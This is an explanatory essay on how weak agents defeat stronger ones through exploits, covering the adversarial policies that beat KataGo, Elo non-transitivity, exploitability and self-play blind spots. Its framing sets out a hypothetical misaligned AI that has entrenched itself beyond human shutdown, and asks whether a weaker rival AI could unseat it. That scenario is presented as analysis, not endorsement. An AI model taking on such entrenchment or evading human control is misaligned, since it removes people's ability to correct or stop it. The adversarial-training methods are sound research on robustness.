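# Weaker agents defeating stronger ones through exploits: what the cases show about AI challengers

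## What does it mean for a weaker AI to beat a stronger one?

A system that beats almost every opponent can still lose repeatedly to a much weaker one that has found a specific flaw in it. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Computer programs have played Go better than any human since about 2017. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, even though that opponent lost to human amateurs. Similar upsets occur in video games, in computer security, and in biology, where parasites live off hosts far larger than themselves.

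These defeats bear on an argument about AI risk. Suppose an AI whose goals conflict with human interests, the incumbent, has entrenched itself so that people can no longer simply switch it off. A later or less well-resourced AI, the challenger, tries to displace it. The challenger is weaker on any general measure, so the obvious forecast is that it loses. Someone might reply that a Go program that amateurs can beat was able to defeat a superhuman one, so perhaps a weak challenger could defeat a superhuman incumbent. Whether that is a good reason for hope depends on how the known upsets worked, what they required, and what we mean by "weaker" and "beat", which are less obvious terms than they look.

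### Policies, exploits and worst cases

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions in each situation. In a Go program, it is whatever turns a board position into a move, even if that is a complicated neural network. Most strong game-playing programs learned their policies through self-play. They played enormous numbers of games against themselves or their earlier versions, and training strengthened whatever had led to wins.

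An exploit is a way of winning that relies on a specific flaw in the opponent rather than on greater general ability. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always throwing paper wins every round against someone who always throws rock. "Always paper" is the best response to that player, meaning the policy that does best against one particular fixed opponent. It does terribly against anyone who notices the pattern and switches to scissors. Because a best response doesn't have to be good against other opponents, a player who is weak in general can still beat a strong one.

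Always throwing paper wins only while the other player keeps throwing rock. An opponent that does not learn or change while under attack is a frozen target. Wang and colleagues assumed a frozen target when they attacked KataGo. This was reasonable, because developers commonly train a model, release it, and leave its weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) unchanged. An AI defending its own hold on power might adapt during the attack.

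Strength can then mean either average-case strength, which is how well a system does against typical opponents, or worst-case strength, which is how well it does against the opponent that suits it least. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against each of 999 ordinary players and loses every game to the thousandth. Its worst-case win rate is zero, but its average win rate over the whole pool is still 98.9%. The average is the useful number for most purposes, but it stops being useful when someone is trying to beat the program, because an attacker who knows about the thousandth player will send that player every time.

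David Wu, who first developed KataGo, made the same distinction after the attacks. In the July 2024 Scientific American article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack and the head of the AI safety non-profit FAR AI, now calls them "typically superhuman".

KataGo was bound to have weak spots. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, perfect play is out of reach, and any imperfect policy must go wrong somewhere. Wang and colleagues assumed this from the start, but they did not know whether anyone could find a weak spot with reasonable effort, since self-play tends to expose the easy ones during training and teach the program to handle them. Likewise, the incumbent almost certainly has flaws, but a challenger learns very little from that alone.

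### What a rating gap predicts

To say that a win is surprising, one needs a forecast to compare it with. The usual tool is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess and which players and researchers now use for many games. Each player carries a number. After a game the winner gains points and the loser drops them, and the transfer is larger when the result was less expected. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If the weaker side sits some number of points, the gap, below the stronger, its expected score per game is

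expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Draws hardly ever happen in modern Go, because the rules give one side an extra half point, so for Go the expected score is in effect the chance of winning.

The formula gives equally rated players an expected score of one half each. With a gap of 200 points, the weaker side should score about 24%, and with a gap of 400 points, 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points, the exponent is 2 and the denominator is 1 + 100, so the weaker side should score 1/101, just under 1%.

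Over ten games at that gap, the weaker side has nearly a one-in-ten chance of winning at least once, so a single upset means little. But if the 1% figure is right and the games are independent, the weaker side would win six or more games in only about one of every five billion ten-game series. Luck therefore doesn't explain a weak opponent winning most of a long series. Even if the rating gap accurately describes both players' results against everyone else, it doesn't predict their results against each other.

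An Elo prediction can be wrong because Elo ratings place all players on a single line. Under the Elo formula, the stronger side's odds of winning are 10^(gap/400) to 1, where the gap is the difference in ratings. Gaps add, so odds multiply. If A is a 10-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 10-to-1 favourite over C, then A has to be a 100-to-1 favourite over C. No choice of ratings makes C the favourite against A. But there are cases where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, which is called non-transitivity.

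A rating can't measure how good the program that beat KataGo is at Go, because its results depend so heavily on its opponent. Its 97% win rate against KataGo, taken alone, would put it about 600 Elo points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would put it far below.

### A three-way test for an exploit

Wang and colleagues use this kind of loop as their criterion for an exploit. They call the player under attack the victim and the policy they train against it the adversary. They count the adversary's win as an exploit when the victim beats some ordinary player who beats the adversary. In their case, the ordinary player was a human amateur.

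The last leg matters most, because without it, an adversary that beats KataGo might just be a better Go player. Wang and colleagues note that a more efficient training method might one day produce a stronger program at a fraction of KataGo's training cost. They write that this could be an important result, but they would hesitate to call it an attack. The middle leg is needed to establish that the victim is a good player.

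An apparently weaker side can win without an exploit. It may simply be lucky, though a long enough series of games rules that out. An advantage in resources is harder to rule out, because "weaker" may describe a player's skill or everything the player brings to the contest. Anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer, or by letting a copy look further ahead before each move. Wang and colleagues call this a degenerate attack, and to rule it out they recorded how much computation their adversary used in training and in play. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

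The remaining way for a weaker player to win is with a head start. A player who begins far enough ahead can lose ground throughout the game and still win.

These differences matter in practice for the challenger. By assumption, it has fewer resources than the incumbent and starts behind. A 1% chance of winning by luck is a poor plan, especially if a failed attempt rules out a second. That leaves exploits, which is why the argument for hope depends so heavily on them and why it matters to keep other kinds of upset out of the evidence.

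### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Shin Jin-seo's recent upset of KataGo is easy to misclassify. In July 2026 Shin, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in a three-game match in Seoul. He resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Two days later he won the second by 4.5 points, and according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), he became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. He won the third on 21 July by 11.5 points.

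A human had beaten a superhuman program twice, but Shin had a two-stone handicap in every game, as 천 notes in the same sentence that announces the record. Shin, playing Black, put two stones on the board before KataGo placed its first. White also normally receives about 7.5 points for moving second, but KataGo received only half a point. In an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse estimates that the two advantages together were worth 18 to 18.5 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) likewise gives Shin an 18.5-point lead at the start of the third game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning.

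Set those figures beside the final margins. Shin began the third game about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained seven points on him. In the second game it gained about fourteen. The program made up ground in both of the games that it lost, and ran out of board before it could make up enough. (Some of that ground Shin gave away on purpose, in Morse's reading, to keep the position simple.)

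Shin does not dispute any of this. He told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, that he chose the handicap himself and does not consider that he beat the AI. He said games without a handicap are still too hard, and a human playing their best would struggle to hold out. The match convinced him that the gap can be narrowed.

The organisers also held KataGo back. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move. It also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse adds that the organisers turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. With those settings, the program picks moves suited to an opponent that searches less deeply than it does, and Morse thinks it might have won the second game with them.

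Shin may also have been lucky. Morse says that FineArt, another top program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals at the same handicap. If Shin's chance in each game had been 10%, he would have won at least two out of three about 3% of the time, which is unlikely but possible. His real chance was probably well above 10%, because the casual games allow only a minute a move, most of FineArt's opponents in them are weaker than Shin, the best player in the world, and none of them was playing a match for prize money. Three games are too few to say much more.

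Shin does not appear to have won through the known flaw that Wang and colleagues' program used, which makes KataGo misjudge whether certain encircled groups of stones will survive. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits the comeback to a strategy of building territory and avoiding fights, and the headline of 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes Shin as saying that he played his own Go instead of imitating the AI. Neither article rules out the flaw. When Lantz asked Morse whether it had played a part, Morse answered that it was "not at all part of how Shin Jinseo won". He is only one commentator, but he had gone through the second and third games for his own audience, and his judgement agrees with the reports of how those games went.

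Shin did use what he knew about KataGo. In the second game he steered into the "flying knife", a very long opening sequence that fills a whole corner and leaves less of the board on which to lose a lead. Morse explains that KataGo's evaluation treated the corner as a fight in which a weaker opponent would make mistakes, but Shin had memorised the right answers beforehand, from KataGo itself. This was certainly preparation against a particular opponent, and perhaps a small exploit. But his moves would have been good against anyone, whereas the program that beat KataGo in 2022 played moves that lose to amateurs.

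The three-way test gives the same result. The first leg holds only with help, because Shin Jin-seo needs a two-stone head start to beat KataGo, and the third fails because no ordinary player beats Shin. His win belongs with the head-start cases, though limits on KataGo's computing time also helped him. In a contest over power, Shin's position corresponds to the incumbent's, because he had the lead. He held it against a better player by keeping the game simple and giving up a few points at a time, and an incumbent could do the same whether or not it was the weaker player.

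## How were superhuman Go programs beaten by a weak opponent?

Unlike Shin Jin-seo, the program that beat KataGo started from an empty board and received no extra points. It also examined far fewer positions before each move than KataGo did. It won because it had learned to create certain rare positions that KataGo badly misjudges.

### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. If the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or eyes, can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group alive if it can avoid capture and dead if it can't, even while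 it is still on the board.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. Computers can't negotiate, so most programs follow the Tromp–Taylor rules, according to the University of Alberta. Under these rules, each player scores one for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects only to their stones. An empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player.

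Wang and colleagues used a version of these rules in which the computer removes some dead stones before it counts. It removes a stone only if the stone could not survive even if its owner kept playing and the opponent never replied. So a stone that human players would consider dead can stay on the board and keep the area around it from counting as territory.

### How KataGo chooses a move

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares KataGo's two parts to a human player's intuition and simulation. The part compared to intuition is a neural network that takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each side's chance of winning.

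The simulation is a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It starts at the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations. On KataGo's own turns, it follows the move with the highest score:

score = average value + α × prior × √N / (1 + n)

The average value is the network's estimate of KataGo's chance of winning, averaged over every position the search has examined after that move. The prior is the probability the network initially gave the move. N is the number of positions examined so far below the current one, n is the number examined after this move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves with a high prior that the search has barely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to find the moves that are worst for KataGo.

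When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages for the positions that led to it. Each walk counts as one visit. Once the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it visited most.

David Wu describes KataGo's training as a feedback loop in an interview adapted for Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network plays better with search than alone, so it learns to predict the moves the search would choose. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger.

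KataGo plays much better with more visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the version they attacked plays at the level of a weak professional. It is superhuman beyond about 128 visits, and at 512 its estimated rating is more than 600 Elo points above the best human's.

### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues gave their adversary a network with 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and started training from random weights. They couldn't start from a copy of KataGo, because they assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights. A random start also made it more likely that training would find KataGo's weaknesses instead of just producing a stronger Go player.

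The adversary then played against a frozen KataGo, rather than against itself as a normal program would. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns too would have trained it to imitate KataGo.

The most important change was to the tree search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, since the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to choose moves on KataGo's turns. A normal search rejects any plan that works only if the opponent blunders, but the adversary's search kept such a plan if KataGo's network was likely to make that blunder.

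The prediction was imperfect because it used the network's immediate choice, while the real KataGo searches before it moves. Wang and colleagues also built a version that ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo was using, so they kept it mainly for comparisons.

The adversary was hard to train at first because a random network loses practically every game against a strong program, so it gets little sign of what it is doing right. KataGo's training method helped because it also teaches a network to predict things like which player will end up owning each point, and the network can learn this even from lost games. The adversary also trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo, whose developers have published its entire training history. It began against an early, weak version and moved to a later one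 once it was winning more than half its games.

The adversary that eventually beat KataGo at full strength trained on a curriculum of 28 stages. In the first eleven, it played successive networks that used no search. In the rest, it played the strongest network with increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits up to 131,072, and had to win 75% of its games at each stage before moving on.

### The passing exploit

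The first adversary this process produced won 1,047 of 1,048 games against a KataGo that played without search. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo have the rest of the board, and drops a few weak stones into KataGo's area. Any competent player would call those stones dead and KataGo far ahead. But KataGo passes before capturing them, and the adversary passes in reply, which ends the game. When the computer counts the score, the adversary gets its corner, but the empty points in KataGo's much larger area belong to nobody because they touch stones of both colours.

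In 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. In every game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by about 86.

Some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit, because KataGo would have won under human rules. Gleave and colleagues accept that the flaw affects only play under computer rules. But KataGo had trained under those rules more often than any others and was set to play by them, with the optional features that make it pass more readily against humans switched off. So it did lose the game it was playing, though the objection is a fair argument against calling the loss a failure to understand Go.

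The flaw was also easy to exploit, but only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. A simple script that plays random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played black without search. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the trained adversary's win rate fell to about 15%. A version that predicted KataGo's replies more accurately won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and the exploit stopped working from 32 visits on.

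Wang and colleagues then fixed this weakness by manually adding a rule that KataGo may pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. The patch reduced KataGo's general strength only slightly, as the patched version still won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search.

But the patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo isn't allowed to pass, so it moves and loses its stones. The team trained another adversary, which learned to set up these standoffs repeatedly, although it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

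### The ring exploit

After KataGo was patched against the passing exploit, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against it, which found a much more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a closed loop. KataGo plays as if the loop were safe and doesn't defend it while the adversary slowly surrounds it and captures the whole group.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, goes through a typical game on the project's *Game analysis* page. KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits a move, put its chance of winning above 90% by move 9, and Pelrine agrees that it was well ahead. At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones became the ring. At move 74 the adversary began enclosing that ring from outside, which took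 more than a hundred moves.

Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could not be saved. It lost by 83.5 points.

The adversary learned this method gradually. About 220 million steps into training, it was capturing large groups that were short of liberties, few of them rings. This worked when KataGo played without search, but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps, the adversary was mostly trying to capture rings, but it had little success against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps.

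Meanwhile it got worse at beating a very early, weak version of KataGo. Pelrine's explanation is that the weak version makes many needless defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group. The stronger versions had learned not to make such moves, which left them easier to trap.

The finished adversary used 600 visits a move. These are its results against the original, unpatched KataGo:

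| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The patched KataGo did about as badly, losing 95.7% of its games at 4,096 visits. The adversary's 72% win rate against KataGo at ten million visits comes from only fifty games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Still, the adversary was probably winning more often than not against an opponent that examined almost 17,000 times as many positions. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits brought no improvement, so it was not winning by looking further ahead.

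The adversary loses by a wide margin when its trap fails. The project's page *Cyclic attack* shows ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to get KataGo to build the ring, so it has almost nothing left if it doesn't capture the ring. A challenger that fought this way would have little to fall back on if its one trap failed.

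The same adversary plays poorly against people. Tony Wang, the lead researcher and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other, according to the project's page *Human games*. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points. The team also let the public play the ring adversary on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's grade.

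One reservation is that the adversary was still predicting its human opponents' replies as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better prediction would have changed much, since the adversary does poorly even against versions of KataGo that differ enough from its target. (The flaw itself is not confined to KataGo. Other strong programs share it, and human players have learned to exploit it by hand.)

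### What KataGo gets wrong

For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games it fluctuates first. In one game documented on Pelrine's page, KataGo's estimate was 91% at move 248 and under 1% at its next turn. It was back above 99% by move 254, then fell and rose once more before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. KataGo's overconfidence greatly helps the attacker, because KataGo has many chances to save the ring but its estimate gives it no reason to take them.

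In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that the cause is how the network learns to count. His hypothesis is that it does something like starting anywhere on a group, following it in every direction, adding up the liberties and eyes along the way, and stopping at the ends. This gives the right total for an ordinary group, but a ring has no ends, so the network would keep going around and count the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties, counted three times, would look like a group with fifteen, which would be in no danger.

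Wu thinks this procedure works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a harder and more accurate one. He had seen other programs misjudge rings a few years earlier, but nobody knew until the attack that an opponent could produce such rings at will.

There is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error. Wang and colleagues took positions containing a ring and broke the ring by changing one or two stones. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone altered the score by at most a point and did not affect which groups were alive or what the best moves were. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently.

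The team then compared the network's internal values for such pairs. Each layer of KataGo's network has 256 channels, which are grids of numbers covering the whole board. The two positions looked much alike at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed sharply across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the team compared the original network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. Those channels showed nothing unusual when the team moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken.

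These tests used only a handful of positions, and they show where the error appears more clearly than why it occurs. The original and retrained networks had already begun to differ in earlier layers, particularly around layer 21, so the channels at layer 26 may be passing on a mistake that starts there. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that people are not entirely sure why networks fail here.

One tempting explanation is KataGo's type of network, a convolutional one, which mostly passes information between neighbouring points. That can't be all of it. On the project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer, a quite different design, also fell to ring attacks. Extra training on rings hasn't removed the flaw either, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

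### Why more search did not save it

Search is meant to correct the network's mistakes, and with unlimited search KataGo would never lose a won game. But the search relies on the network to evaluate each new position it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe now, it will usually still rate it as safe two or four moves later. Nearly every line the search tries is then scored as a win for KataGo, so the averages don't favour the one move that would save the ring. The search finds the danger only when it follows a line to the capture, or close enough that the network no longer rates the ring as safe.

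The falling win rates in the table suggest that search helps, but they don't prove it. KataGo might build fewer rings when it searches more, or the adversary might predict its moves less well. So Pelrine picked ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in two at 5,000 visits and in eight at 500,000.

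Those games came from an earlier adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary had trained against far more search and set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins over KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 of the earlier adversary's wins over KataGo with less search, the average was 6.4. Each extra move adds many more lines that KataGo must search to find the capture.

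Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the finished adversary while using a million visits. They gave KataGo a billion visits to find a saving move, and it chose a losing move in all five.

KataGo won some of its games mainly because the adversary made mistakes. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those nine it had trapped a ring and reached a won position, then blundered and let the ring escape. In all five, the adversary found the right move once it simulated enough of KataGo's search. Ten visits were enough in two of the games, while the hardest case took 100,000. A better attacker using the same exploit would therefore probably have won more than 82% of the 50 games.

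## Why can a player trained against itself be strong and still have large holes?

KataGo never learned to defend a ring of stones, even though self-play is supposed to expose a program's weaknesses and train them away. Game theory explains when self-play does this reliably and why it failed here.

### Measuring the worst case

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Write u(a, b) for the average payoff to a player who uses policy a against policy b, and v for the value of the game, which is what that player would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

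exploitability(b) = (the largest u(a, b) that any policy a can reach) − v

The policy that reaches the maximum is the best response to b. If the players take turns going first, neither has an advantage and v is zero. A policy with zero exploitability then never loses on average, whoever it plays. When both players have such policies, neither can gain by changing policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

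KataGo's exploitability is the average score the best possible opponent would get against it. Nobody can calculate this, because nobody can search every possible policy in Go. But the best opponent does at least as well as any known attacker, so a successful attack gives a lower bound. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that wins 97.3% of its games averages about 0.95 per game. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

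A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained attackers against two Go programs built to the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system. With the programs using 800 visits a move, the attackers won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. Those figures are useless as lower bounds on how exploitable the programs were, since a plain copy of either program would have won half its games. The team then trained an attacker in stages, first against AlphaZero using a single visit a move and eventually against AlphaZero using 800, and the attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the published training curves, give the win rates as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. The improvement came from training the attacker in a better order,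 since AlphaZero had not become any weaker.

The program that lost to 40% of the first attacks was also the stronger of the two, winning about 77% of their games against each other. A developer who compared them only head to head would have picked the one that looked easier to exploit.

### The price of exploiting

Suppose someone plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Always playing paper against them wins 50% of rounds and loses 20%, for an average gain of 0.3 per round. Always playing rock loses an average of 0.1 per round, and always playing scissors loses 0.2. So paper is the best response, and this player's exploitability is 0.3.

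Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1 because scissors beats it every time, so the exploiter is more than three times as exploitable as its victim.

A more careful player could mostly follow the equilibrium policy, which chooses each throw a third of the time and neither gains nor loses on average against anyone. If it follows this policy in most rounds but plays paper in the remaining fraction p, it gains an average of 0.3p per round from the biased opponent but loses an average of p per round to anyone who always throws scissors. The potential loss is more than three times the gain, however small p is.

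An adversary's own weaknesses matter only if an opponent can exploit them. The ring adversary could get away with playing terrible Go because KataGo's weights were frozen and there was no third player. A challenger that relies entirely on one flaw in the incumbent would be vulnerable in the same way, both to the incumbent if it adapts and to any other rival.

A player can reduce the risk by waiting for evidence of a weakness before trying to exploit it. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program that uses the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In a very small version of poker, it won about one big blind (the standard forced bet) per hand against a set of flawed opponents, roughly twice what a comparable program without that record and training won. It also roughly broke even against equilibrium players, but that is weak evidence that it is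 hard to exploit, because a player who always chooses paper in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against an equilibrium player. The flawed opponents also stuck to fixed policies, whereas a cleverer opponent might fake a weakness and then exploit the program's response.

### Skill and cycles

Rock-paper-scissors has no best player, while a game that fitted the Elo formula perfectly would have a strict ranking. Most games fall somewhere in between. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the results of any such game split into two parts:

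payoff of A against B = skill(A) − skill(B) + cyclic(A, B)

A proof in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows how to separate a player's skill from the cyclic part of their results. Skill is the player's average payoff against the whole population, and the cyclic part is whatever skill doesn't explain. The cyclic part averages to zero for each player, so an unexpectedly good result against one opponent must be offset by unexpectedly bad results against others. No other split has these properties.

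In a simplified population of five players, KataGo always beats three evenly matched amateurs, the amateurs always beat the ring adversary, and the adversary always beats KataGo. KataGo has three wins and a loss, a total of +2, which averages 0.4 over the five players (counting a tie with itself). The adversary's average is −0.4 and each amateur's is zero. On skill alone, KataGo should gain 0.8 per game from the adversary, the difference between their averages. It actually loses 1, so the cyclic part of that pairing is −1.8.

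If we remove two of the amateurs, everyone left has one win and one loss, all the skill figures are zero, and the wins form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. So "skill" in this sense depends on who is in the population. KataGo rates so highly because nearly everyone it plays is an ordinary player.

Elo ratings capture only the skill part, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) traces their wrong predictions to the cyclic part they omit. But a wrong prediction doesn't prove a loop exists. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe cases in which A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by a wide margin. If A wins 55% of its games against each of them and B wins 95% of its games against C, Elo ranks B first because of its many wins over C, even though A beats both. An upset against the ratings is therefore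 weaker evidence of an exploit than the full loop that Wang and colleagues required.

A clear ranking of agents does not rule out a cycle among them. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems to lose to everyone may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, anyone who had tested the ring adversary only against human amateurs would have dismissed it as a bad Go player.

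### Do cycles disappear at the top?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles shrink as players approach perfect play. They picture a game as a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the amount of cycling among policies at that height. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few policies lose to everything, and very wide in the middle. It narrows again towards the upper end, where results depend less and less on how the players' styles match up.

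"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies at intermediate skill levels, in which each policy beats the next and the last beats the first. No one would use these policies in practice. Each side spends the opening placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identifying number. Both sides then look up the two numbers in a fixed table, and the side listed as the loser resigns.

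The evidence for the narrow upper part is experimental. The team generated about a thousand players for each of several small board games, mostly by varying how far ordinary search programs looked ahead, and recorded the results of every pairing. The results had the expected shape, but the Go boards were only 3×3 and 4×4. None of these players had trained to beat a particular opponent, so the sample was unlikely to contain anything like the ring adversary.

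On a full-sized board, KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the loop includes both superhuman and novice play. Wang and colleagues present it as evidence against the idea that skill mostly decides results among very strong players. It certainly rules out the simplest version of the spinning top model, in which the game divides into layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. The three players would all have to share a layer, which would stretch from weak amateurs to KataGo.

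Czarnecki and colleagues expect real games to be less neat. They sort policies into looser groups, where a stronger group as a whole at least breaks even with a weaker one, although individual members may lose. They expect these groups to get smaller towards the top, but a single loop can't show how large they are. KataGo may also sit much lower on the spinning top than its record against people suggests, since a player can be far better than any human without being close to perfect. Perfect play can't be exploited, so such loops must eventually disappear as play approaches it.

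### What self-play never visits

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version of a player to beat the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, the player would cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this method implicitly relies on a version that beats its predecessor also beating all earlier versions. That assumption holds in games of pure skill, but not in games with a large cyclic part.

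An older procedure called fictitious play fixes this. Each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play, rather than to the opponent's latest policy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players keep switching throws, but their long-run averages settle at one third for each throw. In any two-player zero-sum game the averages converge to an equilibrium, so this idealised self-play ends in a policy that nobody can exploit.

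The guarantee depends on finding an exact best response every time and on continuing without limit. A real program instead makes small adjustments to a neural network based on the games it happens to play. Timbers and colleagues note that self-play exposes an agent to only a particular range of play. An opponent can leave that range with legal moves, either on purpose or by playing badly, and the network then has to evaluate positions unlike those it was trained on.

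KataGo's ring flaw fits this explanation well. Killing a ring takes a long, deliberate plan, and in self-play both sides use the same network. If the network rates the ring as safe, the side that could attack it doesn't, and the game ends without the loss that would have corrected the mistake. A shared blind spot can therefore survive an enormous amount of training. League training is meant to avoid this problem by keeping a varied set of opponents.

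### Aiming at equilibrium directly

Counterfactual regret minimisation, which poker researchers have long used, deals with unvisited positions more directly. It runs through the game repeatedly with two policies playing each other. At each decision point, it calculates how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and adds the result to a running total called the action's regret. The next policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. The calculation weights each decision point by how likely the cards and the opponent's actions are to lead there, but assumes the player was trying to reach it. The policy therefore improves even in situations it normally avoids. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of these policies converges to an equilibrium.

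Self-play can produce a player with almost no holes when the game is small enough. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that the program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet. Even the best possible counter-strategy would gain next to nothing against it. The game has about 10^14 decision points, and solving it took more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage.

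No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, can have more than 10^160 decision points. The leading programs of the time therefore solved a simplified game, which lumped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, and translated each real situation into its nearest simplified equivalent. The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker championship were very evenly matched, separated by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand in their matches against each other.

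Lisý and Bowling attacked the programs that came second and third, along with two older ones. They let their attacker query a program's policy, so it could calculate exactly how likely the program was to hold each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, given its bets so far. The attacker then made whichever bet looked best assuming nobody bet again. This is a crude way to play, but every program lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to it, when folding every hand would have lost only 0.75.

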